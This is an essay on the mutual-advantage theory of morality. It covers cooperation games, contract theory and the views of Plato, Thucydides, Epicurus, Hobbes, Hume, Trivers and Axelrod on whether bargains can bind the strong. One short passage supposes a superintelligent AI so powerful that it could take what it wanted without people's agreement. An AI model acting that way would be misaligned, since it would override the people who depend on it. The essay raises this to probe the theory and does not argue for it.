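# Morality as cooperation within a group, and whether it can bind a far more powerful agent

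## What it means to treat moral rules as terms of cooperation

Philosophers have long suspected that moral rules are terms of cooperation. Rules such as "share the catch", "keep your word" and "do not steal" would then let people live and work together, and each person would do better with the rules than without them. The mutual-advantage account is the form of this view in which every party has a self-interested reason both to accept the rules and to keep them. Versions of it run from Plato's *Republic* through Thomas Hobbes and David Hume to modern biology and game theory. Part of its appeal is that it assumes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry explains that philosophers in this tradition doubt that morality can rest on divine will or on some ideal of human nature, so they start from people who want things and can get more of them together. The account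 has always had difficulty with someone strong enough to do without the others.

### A band that hunts and shares

Suppose each of five hunters makes a kill on one day in four, at random. One animal feeds all five for a day, and the meat spoils overnight. A hunter who eats only what he kills goes hungry on 75 days in a hundred. If all five share, they go hungry only when every one of them fails, which happens on about 24 days in a hundred (0.75 to the fifth power). They kill no more animals than before, but each hunter eats on more days. A hunter who makes a kill has more meat than he can eat before it spoils, so he loses little by giving most of it away, and the others benefit a great deal.

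Now the band catches one hunter hiding meat and stops sharing with him. He goes hungry on 75 days again, and the remaining four go hungry on about 32 days instead of 24. Shutting him out hurts them too, but far less than it hurts him.

These numbers are invented, but foragers do live with this kind of risk. Hunter-gatherer societies could not survive without sharing food to even out the luck of the hunt, according to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes sharing as a type of social insurance that also helps households through illness, accident and disability. The people who share treat it as a moral matter. In northeastern Oaxaca, Mexico, Indigenous hunters who kill a white-nosed coati, a relative of the raccoon, give portions to relatives, neighbours or others in the hunting party. According to *Biocultural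 Ethnoecology of Nasua narica*, their values of trust and shared responsibility regulate who may take game.

A hunter who gives meat away today expects something in return but has no guarantee of it. Trust means accepting that kind of vulnerability because one expects the other person to act well. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers adopts a similar definition in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022). The hunter can receive help in return in two ways. In direct reciprocity, people who deal with each other repeatedly help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who are known to help others, so the hunter's reputation may bring him help from someone he never fed.

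Exclusion means refusing to cooperate further with a rule-breaker, and it ranges from one partner keeping away to the whole group expelling them. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gächter (1999) quote an observer of the 1984 British miners' strike, who saw mining communities throw strike-breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs and make them sing on their own in chapel. The penalty was probably worse among early humans. Kuipers, drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, writes that people who could not learn and follow their group's norms faced exclusion and death.

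Leverage is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do to them. The band has leverage over the man who hid the meat because it can raise his number of hungry days from 24 to 75.

### Three separate claims

It is easy to draw more from the story of the band than it supports, because three claims run together in it.

The explanatory claim is that groups have moral rules because the rules make cooperation possible. On this account, bands that shared did better, so rules about sharing spread. The motivational claim is that each member has reason to obey the rules because obeying them benefits her. The justificatory claim is that a person owes duties only to those with whom she has reason to agree on terms of cooperation.

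There is a fair amount of evidence for the explanatory claim. Kuipers reports work by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours, dividing goods fairly and respecting property. They checked the ethnographic records of 60 societies and found that the behaviour was almost always mentioned, and always favourably. How much of morality this explains is disputed. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Kuipers quotes, accepts that moralities began with cooperation but denies that all of them are merely collections of solutions to cooperation problems. Critics of Curry cite rules about sex, dead bodies and, in India, cattle as counterexamples.

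Even if the explanatory claim is entirely true, the motivational claim can fail for a particular person. Suppose a hunter kills an animal far from camp, with no witness, and has to decide whether to carry it home. Sharing rules helped his ancestors survive, but that does not mean sharing benefits him today. If nobody will ever find out, he eats better by hiding the meat.

If the justificatory claim is right, the band owes nothing to a child born unable ever to hunt or gather, or to a stranger from across the river whose help it will never need. Most people would reject that, and the history of how sharing rules arose does not show that they are mistaken, because how a rule began does not settle whom it protects. The justificatory claim could be false even if every member of the band always had a selfish reason to obey the rules.

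In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2025) makes a related distinction between the content of morality and the reasons for accepting it as a normally overriding standard. He points out that even a complete and consistent list of right and wrong acts would leave the question of acceptance open, because the list might only record what a society has drilled into its members. He adds that accepting morality concerns what people may demand of others as well as what they must do themselves. The question "why be moral?" therefore omits half of the issue, which is whether those who would benefit from a rule have reason to put up with its absence.

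### Why self-interest alone defeats cooperation

A simple case raises a problem for the motivational claim. Two hunters from distant bands agree to swap meat for flint. Each is to leave a closed bag at an agreed spot and pick up the other's. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear of the swap. Each can fill the bag (cooperate) or leave it empty (defect). This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoffs in units of benefit, with the row hunter's first.

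| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other hunter fills his bag, a hunter earns 5 by leaving his own empty and 3 by filling it. If the other leaves his bag empty, the first earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by filling his own. Defecting, or leaving the bag empty, is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Both hunters reason like this and end with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by filling their bags. Promising beforehand to fill them does not help, because each hunter still earns more by breaking the promise.

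Kuipers thinks the model is at fault because it leaves out trustworthiness, and he proposes adding it to the payoffs, with one point added for cooperating and one subtracted for defecting. In his version of the game, where the payoffs are years in prison, this makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With the payoffs above, the two choices would only tie, at 4 each, when the other player cooperates, so the weight would have to be slightly larger. He expects the objection that the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and replies that this is the point of the change.

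He may well be describing people correctly, but this supports the mutual-advantage account less than it seems to. If the extra point represents the future value of a good reputation, the hunters are no longer meeting once in secret. If it represents caring about trustworthiness for its own sake, the hunter already has the moral motive, and the account was supposed to persuade people who lack it. Repeated dealings are a more promising defence, and under some conditions they do make cooperation advantageous.

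The same trouble appears in larger groups. In the public goods game that Fehr and Gächter ran, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, at the same moment, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it in. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. She loses 0.6 on each token, so she earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But the group receives 1.6 for each token, a net gain of 0.6. If all four players give all 20 of their tokens, each ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If only one player gives everything and the other three give nothing, the contributor ends with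 8.

Real players' behaviour moved towards that prediction. By the tenth and last round, between 53 and 75 per cent of subjects gave nothing and the rest gave little. Contributions held up much better when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. That result supports the account less than it seems to, because a purely selfish player would leave others to pay for the punishment. The hunting band has a milder version of the same problem, since the four who shut out the cheat accept eight more hungry days in a hundred.

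### Bargaining from strength and justifying to everyone

If people fail to cooperate when each acts on their own calculations, they might do better by agreeing on rules. Contract theories of morality start from this idea but disagree about what gives the agreement its authority.

Contractarianism is the contract theory in which self-interested parties bargain from their actual positions. It descends from Hobbes, and its most complete modern statement is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on the philosopher Jan Narveson, the parties are motivated to agree both because they are vulnerable to attack by one another and because they can all gain from working together.

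Contractualism is the contract theory in which rules must be justifiable to each person, whatever that person's bargaining power. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In John Rawls's related version, the parties choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, so nobody can press an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry distinguishes contractualists, who start from the equal moral status of persons, from contractarians, who start from mutual self-interest. Both expect people to want to justify themselves to others, but contractarians see this as a way of getting others to do what serves one's interests, while contractualists see it as a moral motive in its own right.

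Scanlon now partly regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. In his view, it rests on the reasons individuals have for accepting or rejecting principles, with each person's reasons weighed against everyone else's. He objects that Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus leave out this weighing. In Gaus's account, other people's reasons affect what is justifiable to a person only if she cares about those people or if their likely actions affect her. The second condition amounts to leverage, so the reasons of someone who has no leverage, and whom nobody cares about, do not count.

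Scanlon's own theory has a different weak point, which is explaining why anyone should care about justifiability to others. He answers that standards justifiable to all are a way of living together that people have good reason to accept, and he admits that he does not see how to go deeper. He has no further argument for a person who is unmoved by this. A contractarian can also appeal to that person's own interests, but this works only to the extent that the people it is meant to protect have leverage over her.

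### Where the bargain starts

Whether a weak party gains from an agreement depends on what the agreement is compared with. The no-agreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other then does. The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the two had never met. An agreement can leave a weak party better off than it would be at the no-agreement point but worse off than at the no-interaction baseline.

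Suppose a small band lives in a valley and a larger one on the hill above. If they had never met, the valley band would have 10 units of food and the hill band 20. They do meet, and if they cannot agree, the hill band raids the valley. It takes 8 units and spends 4 on the fighting, leaving the valley band with 2 and the hill band with 24. If they make peace and hunt together, they have 34 units between them. Suppose also that each bargain splits the gain over its starting point equally between the bands.

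| | Valley band | Hill band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two never meet | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Bargaining fails and the hill band raids | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Peace, with gains measured from the no-agreement point | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Peace, with gains measured from the no-interaction baseline | 12 | 22 | 34 |

If the bands split the gain from peace equally, starting from what each would have without an agreement, the valley band ends up with 6. That is more than the 2 it would get otherwise, so it has reason to sign, and there is no fighting. But it is still 4 units worse off than if the hill band had never existed. Even if it won the whole gain of 8, it would only get back to the 10 it would have had without the hill band, so the equal split is not to blame. Rawls described this kind of result as "to each according to his threat advantage".

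Contractarians can try to rule out threats with the Lockean proviso, a condition modelled on John Locke's ideas that bars a party from bettering itself by making others worse off. The proviso would exclude the raid and move the bargain towards the last row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma this creates. If the proviso is a moral rule that comes before the bargain, the bargain is no longer the source of morality, but without the proviso the result may not be moral at all. There is also a practical difficulty, because the fairer bargain in the last row gives the hill band 22 and it can get 24 by raiding, so on these figures accepting that bargain is against its interests.

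### Four conditions

Hume and Rawls held that rules of justice arise only under what Rawls called the circumstances of justice, conditions such as moderate scarcity and rough equality of power. For the motivational claim it helps to be more specific. The account relies on four conditions:

1. Each party needs the others. The hunters share because none of them can count on a kill.
2. Others notice breaches. The hunter alone with his kill is a problem for the account because this condition fails.
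3. Exclusion hurts. A man who could walk over the ridge and join another band the same evening would have little to fear from his own.
4. Nobody is strong enough to ignore exclusion. The others must be able to make their refusal stick.

A man might suffer badly if his group excluded him, yet be able to prevent it. Suppose a sixth hunter joins a band of five and is stronger than the other five together. He needs their help to drive game, they see everything he does, and he would eat badly if they stopped working with him. But they cannot stop, because he would beat them if they tried. He may treat them well out of affection, or because he thinks he should, but on the mutual-advantage account his only reason to do so is to keep them fit for work.

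A far more powerful agent would break this fourth condition. The prospect of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, makes this point pressing now. Such a system might depend on people for some things, at least for a time, and people might notice much of what it did. But if it could take what it wanted without their agreement, their refusal to cooperate would not matter to it.

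## Justice as a bargain among near-equals, from Glaucon to Hume

Greek writers noticed early that a bargain over justice offers little to a man strong enough to refuse it. In Book II of *The Republic* (358e–359b), Plato gives the argument to Glaucon, who wants to hear Socrates refute it. Glaucon says that doing injustice is naturally good and suffering it naturally bad, and that the harm of suffering it outweighs the good of doing it. People who have done and suffered injustice, and who cannot do it without also suffering it, agree to give up both. They make laws and covenants, and they call whatever the law requires just. Justice on this view is a compromise between the best position, doing wrong and escaping punishment, and the worst, suffering wrong with no power to retaliate. Glaucon says that a man able to resist such an agreement would be mad to submit to it.

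Some invented figures illustrate how strong a man must be to do better outside the compact. Suppose each person gains 5 by wronging others and loses 8 from their wrongs. Without a compact he ends at −3, and a compact that stops all the wrongs brings him back to 0. A man who can fend off half of the wrongs against him loses only 4, so he ends at +1 without the compact and would be worse off if he signed. On these figures, anyone who can fend off more than three-eighths of the wrongs is better off outside. The parties therefore need not be exact equals, but a man can do better outside the compact long before he is invulnerable.

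Glaucon's best-known thought experiment is about escaping detection more than about strength. Gyges, a Lydian shepherd, finds a ring that can make him invisible. He then seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased. He concludes that people are just only because they have to be. His evidence is thin, because he relies on what he thinks everybody privately believes. But he does not need the prediction to hold for everybody. A man who wore the ring and still did not steal would need some reason besides advantage, and the bargain does not supply one.

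Glaucon then makes the test harder. At 360e to 361d he describes a perfectly unjust man who has a spotless reputation, money, friends and the force to get his way if his injustice comes to light. He compares this man with a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked until he dies, and asks which is happier. Indirect reciprocity cannot help the just man, because his reputation is bad. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is good for the soul of the person who has it, an answer that does not depend on a bargain.

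### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that wanted to stay neutral. In the negotiation described in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Book 5, chapter 89), the Athenians decline to discuss whether they are in the right. They say that questions of right arise only between parties of equal power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of what Greeks could argue than of what the envoys said.

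The Melians therefore have to argue from Athenian self-interest. In chapter 90 they call the appeal to fairness a common protection, which Athens should preserve because it may need it one day, since its enemies would take the heaviest revenge if it fell. This gives a strong party a real reason for restraint, but only in proportion to the chance that it will become weak. The Athenians answer that they will take the risk. Later the Melians warn that an attack on one neutral will turn the others into enemies. The Athenians reply that the mainland states hardly worry them, and that they are more concerned about independent islanders and their own resentful subjects.

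Reputation even works against the Melians, because an empire that rules by fear can be harmed by being known for restraint. The Athenians explain in chapter 95 that friendship with an independent Melos would damage them by making them look weak to their subjects.

Athens offered to let Melos keep its land if it became a tributary ally, and the envoys said openly that both sides would gain, since Athens would rather have the island undamaged. This bargain is measured from the no-agreement point, like the valley band's first peace with the hill band. The Melians refused. After a siege they surrendered, and Thucydides records that the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 of their own settlers to the island.

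In chapter 105 the Athenian envoys argue in their defense that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do so too if they had Athens's power. Perhaps they would have, but while that would help to explain what Athens did, it would not justify it.

### Epicurus on those who make no compact

About a century later, Epicurus argued in *Principal Doctrines* that justice is nothing more than the compact. He describes natural justice as an agreement for mutual benefit, neither to harm nor to be harmed (Doctrine 31), and says it does not exist apart from the agreements people make at particular times and places (Doctrine 33). If circumstances change and a just arrangement is no longer useful to the companions who share it, it stops being just (Doctrine 38). A member of a community who became so strong that the old terms no longer benefited him could therefore claim that the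 terms had lapsed and that he was not breaking them.

Doctrine 32 deals with those outside any compact. In Peter Saint-Andre's translation, Epicurus says that there is neither justice nor injustice "with regard to" animals that cannot make such a covenant. In the Hicks translation, animals that cannot make compacts with one another are themselves "without either justice or injustice", which could mean merely that wolves do no injustice to one another. Saint-Andre's version also means that people do no injustice to wolves. The Greek phrase *pros tauta*, "towards these", seems to favour Saint-Andre's version. Epicurus extends the point to peoples who could not or would not make a covenant, so one side's refusal is enough to leave both without justice. This would apply to Athens and Melos, since Athens refused the treaty the Melians wanted.

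Epicurus has an answer to the story of Gyges. He says in Doctrine 34 that injustice is bad because of the fear of those who punish it, not in itself. He adds in Doctrine 35 that this fear never ends, because a man who secretly breaks the compact may escape notice countless times but can't be sure until he dies that he has escaped for good. This is a reasonable argument to give an ordinary thief, but it doesn't apply to someone whose ring really works or whom no one could punish.

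*Social Contract in Epicureanism* offers a more generous reading, in which the virtue of justice is an unfailing disposition to keep compacts. This disposition brings a freedom from distress that goes beyond the benefit of keeping any single compact, because the just person never weighs up whether to cheat. But a person who feels no distress when he cheats gains nothing by acquiring the disposition.

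### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explicitly states the premise about strength that the bargain depends on. People differ in body and mind, he writes in chapter 13, but not by enough for anyone to claim a benefit that others may not claim too. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. People can therefore differ in strength as long as each is vulnerable to the rest. The premise would be false of a man who could uncover every plot and defeat every alliance.

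Hobbes gives a second argument for equality in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*. His ninth law requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals by nature. Even if nature has made men unequal, he says, they must admit equality, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. On this argument, the weak can secure equal terms simply by refusing any others. But this works only if their refusal leaves the strong worse off, and a conqueror who can impose peace does not need their agreement.

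Chapter 15 also contains Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a character named after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. But he asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it benefits the breaker, especially if the benefit is large enough to free a man from other people's power as well as their blame. His example is a kingdom won by unjust violence, which is also how Gyges gains his.

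Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can compel performance. This excludes the two hunters with their closed bags, since neither has any security that the other will perform. He argues first that an act likely to ruin a man is unreasonable even if luck turns it to his advantage. Second, nobody can defend himself without allies in a condition of war, so a man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers can expect no protection beyond his own strength. A society would take him in or keep him only by mistake. He cannot reasonably count on other people's mistakes, and he will die if they cast him out.

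This is a strong argument against open treachery. Against a secret breach it is weaker, because Hobbes says that the man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" his opinion, and a man who breaks it in secret declares nothing. Hobbes has to fall back on the danger of discovery. Suppose the breach gains a man *g*, discovery would cost him *L*, and the chance of discovery is *q*. On average he comes out ahead whenever

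*g* > *q* × *L*.

If he would lose a thousand times as much from exclusion as he gains from the breach, breaking the covenant benefits him only when the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand. So Hobbes is right that a prudent man will rarely risk his place in a society he cannot live without. But Hobbes also wants to show that breaking a covenant is always against reason, and here he treats every reliance on others' ignorance as reckless. Some breaches are safe, and a careful man can sometimes tell which. David Gauthier later tried to close this gap in the argument by asking which disposition it is rational to have, instead of which act benefits the agent.

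The reply fails more completely against an agent who needs no society. For him *L* is zero, so any gain is enough, whether or not anyone finds out. Hobbes also argues that trying to seize a kingdom is unreasonable, because the rebel cannot expect to succeed and because success would teach others to overthrow him in the same way. These are sensible warnings to a human rebel, but they would not deter an agent who was sure to win and whom no imitator could remove.

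### Irresistible power

Hobbes accepts this consequence in a passage about God. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* he writes that all men by nature had a right to everything, including a right to reign over all the rest. Since nobody could obtain this by force, each person's safety required him to give up the right and help set up a sovereign. But if one man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule and defend himself and everyone else at his own discretion. Hobbes holds that dominion over all men belongs naturally to anyone with such power, and he concludes that God may rule people and afflict them as he pleases because he is omnipotent, not because he created them.

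A "right" in this sense is mainly a liberty. The irresistible ruler has never given up the freedom that everyone else gave up for safety, so he wrongs nobody when he uses it. Hobbes's theory therefore gives him positive permission to do as he likes. In Hobbes's view, only God is powerful enough to have this permission. An ordinary tyrant cannot claim it, however large his army, because he has to sleep and his guards may turn on him.

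The first of Epicurus's doctrines describes a blissful and immortal being that has no troubles and causes none for others. It feels neither anger nor gratitude, which Epicurus says come from weakness. His gods leave people alone because they want nothing from them, whereas the Athenians at Melos expected gods to rule wherever they could. No compact protects anyone in either case, so the safety of the weak depends on what the strong happen to want.

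### Hume's two farmers

Hume shared the view that justice begins in self-interest, but he gave feeling a larger part in sustaining it. In Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), part 2, section 5, he describes two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but neither feels kindness for the other or trusts the other's gratitude, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

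Suppose a day's help leaves the helper 2 worse off and saves the other farmer corn worth 5. If both help, each gains 3. But once the farmer whose corn ripens first has been helped, he has his 5, and helping in return the next day would only leave him 2 worse off. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help on the first day, so neither gains anything. Unlike the hunters with their bags, the farmers act one after the other, so the first to help has to trust the second.

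Hume thinks moralists cannot cure people of selfishness but can show them a better way to satisfy it. A man will help a neighbour he has no affection for, Hume writes, because he foresees that the neighbour will return the service in the hope of another. Promises strengthen this arrangement because anyone who says "I promise" exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. With the figures above, a farmer who breaks his promise saves 2 this year but loses 3 in every later year in which his neighbour would have worked with him, so he has good reason to keep it.

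The penalty is a form of exclusion, so it deters only people who will need help again. A farmer whose sons will be old enough to bring in the whole harvest next year saves his 2 by not helping and loses nothing.

Hume thought that, even among equals, self-interest is the original motive for justice but sympathy is the source of the moral approval people attach to it. In section 2 he says that self-interest moves people to set up rules of justice and is strong enough to make them follow those rules in a small society. In a large one, people easily lose sight of this interest because no single theft seems to threaten the whole society. They still condemn injustice, even when it doesn't harm them, because they share the victims' uneasiness through sympathy. He adds that sympathy can shape what people approve of but is too weak to control their passions, so parents, schooling and concern for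 reputation have to help.

### When justice has no use

In the *Treatise*, Hume describes the circumstances of justice: people are selfish, with only limited generosity, and the things they want are scarce and easy to take from them. In section 3 of the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that usefulness to the public is the sole origin of justice. He supports this by imagining each of these circumstances changed in turn and asking whether justice would still be useful.

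| What changes | Hume's illustration | Why rules of property lose their use |
|---|---|---|
| Nature supplies more than anyone can want | Air and water | Anyone can replace what another person takes |
| Everyone cares for others as much as for himself | Close families | Nobody needs protection from anybody |
| There is too little to keep most people alive | A shipwreck or a starving city under siege | Keeping the rules no longer preserves society |
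| A virtuous man falls among ruffians | Life beyond the protection of law | His restraint makes neither him nor others safer |
| Each person can live and reproduce alone | An imagined solitary species | Restraint towards others serves no purpose |

At paragraph 3.18, Hume also imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would be under no restraint of justice towards them and they could own nothing. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them.

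Hume's reasoning follows from his earlier account of usefulness. Rules of property are useful because people who can take one another's goods will otherwise live in conflict, and everyone loses. When the creatures cannot fight back or withhold anything we need, taking their goods never inconveniences us, so a rule against it would have no use. Hume adds that our dealings with them would not amount to a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

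The obvious reply to Hume is that losing their possessions would be very inconvenient for the creatures. If they belonged to the public whose benefit justifies a rule, a rule protecting their property would be useful, and Hume's own principle would support it. He can exclude them only by assuming that the public consists of those who have some power over one another. A reader can accept that usefulness is the source of justice and still reject that assumption, and philosophers since the 1980s have argued over how to include the powerless.

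Humanity responds instead to suffering, and a creature can suffer whether or not it can retaliate. In the *Treatise*, Hume observes that our humanity would lead us to relieve the miserable even if we had no obligation to do so. He can therefore say that we ought to be gentle with the weaker species while denying that it has rights. The difference would matter to the creatures, who could hope for kindness but could not demand anything as their due or complain of theft when we took their food.

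Hume next says that people stand in this position towards animals. The great superiority of Europeans over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought them wrong about the facts. But if they had been right, his account would have given their victims little to appeal to except kindness, which had already failed to restrain the Europeans.

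Hume then says that in many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and that men acting together have the physical force to maintain this "severe tyranny". But he thinks women can commonly break the men's alliance through charm and persuasion, and so gain a share in the rights of society. He rightly calls the men's rule a tyranny, but his argument about the weaker species makes it hard to say that women without such leverage would be suffering an injustice.

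In paragraph 3.21, Hume is more hopeful and describes justice spreading as people have more to do with one another. Rules that first hold within a family extend to several families when they unite, and then to separate societies when they begin to trade. Hume describes only growth, but if usefulness sets the boundary of justice, people who stop being useful to their neighbours could fall outside it again.

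### The sensible knave

Even among equals, one person can sometimes gain by an injustice that nobody will punish. Hume discusses this problem in section 9 of the *Enquiry*. He first asks what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that every duty is in each individual's true interest. He thinks he can show this for nearly all the virtues, but that justice may be an exception. His example is a "sensible knave" who agrees that society needs property and that honesty is generally the best policy. The knave usually keeps the rules but breaks them when he can add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society.

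The knave is harder to answer than Gyges or the Foole. He has no magic ring and does not want a throne. He relies on Hume's own point in the *Treatise* that a single act of justice may go against a person's interest even though the whole scheme benefits everyone. If he cheats once, the scheme survives and he continues to benefit from it.

In his answer, at 9.23 to 9.25, Hume concedes that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that satisfies him. If his heart does not rebel against treachery, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. An honest man, Hume says, feels an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and he values his peace of mind and a clear view of his own conduct.

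Hume does make one appeal to ordinary advantage. Knaves who mean to cheat moderately and in secret often give in to one temptation too many, get caught and lose everyone's trust. This is Hobbes's point about the danger of discovery, and it applies only to knaves who misjudge the risk. Hume therefore also argues that knaves who succeed are the greatest dupes of all, because they have given up the enjoyment of a good character, "with themselves at least", for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

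This could be called an argument from self-interest, since peace of mind is a benefit, but honesty brings that benefit only to someone whom dishonesty would trouble. A knave who sleeps well after a fraud keeps his peace of mind, and he may be very fond of the gewgaws he gained. At 9.21 Hume comes closest to giving such a man a reason to be honest. He asks which ruling passion a person would choose if he could remodel his own disposition, and recommends benevolence because it is pleasant in itself, leaves good memories and wins other people's goodwill. That may be good advice for someone who has yet to choose, but it gives less reason to the knave, who already has his passions and can win goodwill by seeming honest. In the *Treatise* Hume traces the honest man's feelings to sympathy and to parents who teach their children from infancy to regard breaking the rules as base. Someone without that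 sympathy or upbringing might find nothing in Hume's answer to stop him from cheating.

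## Reciprocity in biology and game theory, 1971 to 1998

Hume assumed that people have some sympathy for one another, but Charles Darwin had to ask how natural selection could have produced it. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he doubts that the loyal and sympathetic members of a tribe would raise more children than the selfish and treacherous ones. A man ready to die rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character.

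Darwin gave several reasons why people might help their tribe even at a cost to themselves. A man learns that people who help usually get help in return, and Darwin thought that helping from this "low motive" could become a habit. The tribe's praise and blame also encourage him to help. Darwin also argued that a tribe with many loyal members would defeat most others, so loyalty could spread even if it cost individuals something. But the selfish members of a victorious tribe also benefit from the victory, and if they still raise more children than the loyal ones, loyalty will decline within that tribe.

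In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how helping relatives can evolve. Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping them can spread if *r*, the degree of relatedness, exceeds the number of offspring the helper loses divided by the number the relative gains. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the sibling has to gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. This does not explain why unrelated people help each other.

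### Trivers on rescue and resentment

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how helping a stranger could benefit the helper's own line of descent. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless someone jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if everyone needs rescuing at some time, and those who rescue others are rescued in turn, each person's risk of death falls from one in two to about one in ten, half of it as rescuer and half as the person in the water. Someone who accepts a rescue and never attempts one does better still, so the arrangement lasts only if people stop rescuing cheats.

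Trivers suggested that several human emotions regulate this kind of exchange. Gratitude makes people return help, especially when the helper gave up a lot to provide it. Moralistic anger stops people from continuing to help someone who gives nothing back. It may also frighten the cheat into changing his ways or, in extreme cases, lead others to injure or exile him. Guilt prompts a cheat to make amends before his partners abandon him.

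People clearly have these emotions, but Trivers had much less evidence that selection produced them for these purposes. If he was right, the honest man's antipathy to treachery, which Hume could describe but not explain, exists partly because it brought his ancestors reliable partners. But this explanation would not help Hume answer the knave. Trivers also expected selection to favour subtle cheats who give back slightly less than they receive, and people who can fake guilt or indignation.

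### How likely another meeting must be

A repeated donation game shows when reciprocity benefits both sides. Two players meet, and each can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. After each meeting they meet again with probability *w*, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings in all. Each player helps at the first meeting and stops helping if the other refuses.

If both keep helping, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who never helps receives *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better when

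(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

*w* > *c*/*b*.

For Hume's two farmers, a day's help takes 2 from the helper and saves the other farmer corn worth 5, so the chance *w* of another harvest together must exceed 0.4. The table shows the totals for three values of *w*.

| Chance of another meeting | Expected meetings | Total from helping | Total from never helping |
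|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

When help is easy to give and matters a great deal to the recipient, even a small chance of meeting again makes it worth giving. A hunter with spare meat therefore has reason to share it.

### Permanent retaliation

The two hunters who swapped closed bags can escape their dilemma in a similar way if they keep swapping. A hunter earned 5 for cheating an honest partner, 3 if both were honest, 1 if both cheated, and 0 if he was honest and his partner cheated. Suppose each hunter fills his bag until the other hands over an empty one, and then never fills his again. Let δ be the weight a hunter gives to a benefit one swap ahead, compared with the same benefit now. δ is lower if he is impatient or if the swaps may soon stop.

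A hunter who always fills his bag can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One who cheats now gets 5 and then 1 for ever, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least one half. Cheating gains the hunter 2 today and loses him 2 at every later swap, and when δ is one half those later losses are worth exactly 2 today.

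For reciprocity to work, the hunters must not know which swap will be the last. If they did, both would cheat on that one, since neither could punish the other afterward. They would then have no reason to be honest on the swap before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier swap.

### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations assume a particular kind of partner. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), to find out which strategies do well against many kinds. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Game theorists from several disciplines sent in 14 programs for the first tournament, and Axelrod added another that moved at random. Each program played every other for 200 moves. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.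 It averaged about 504 points a match, while unbroken cooperation would have earned 600.

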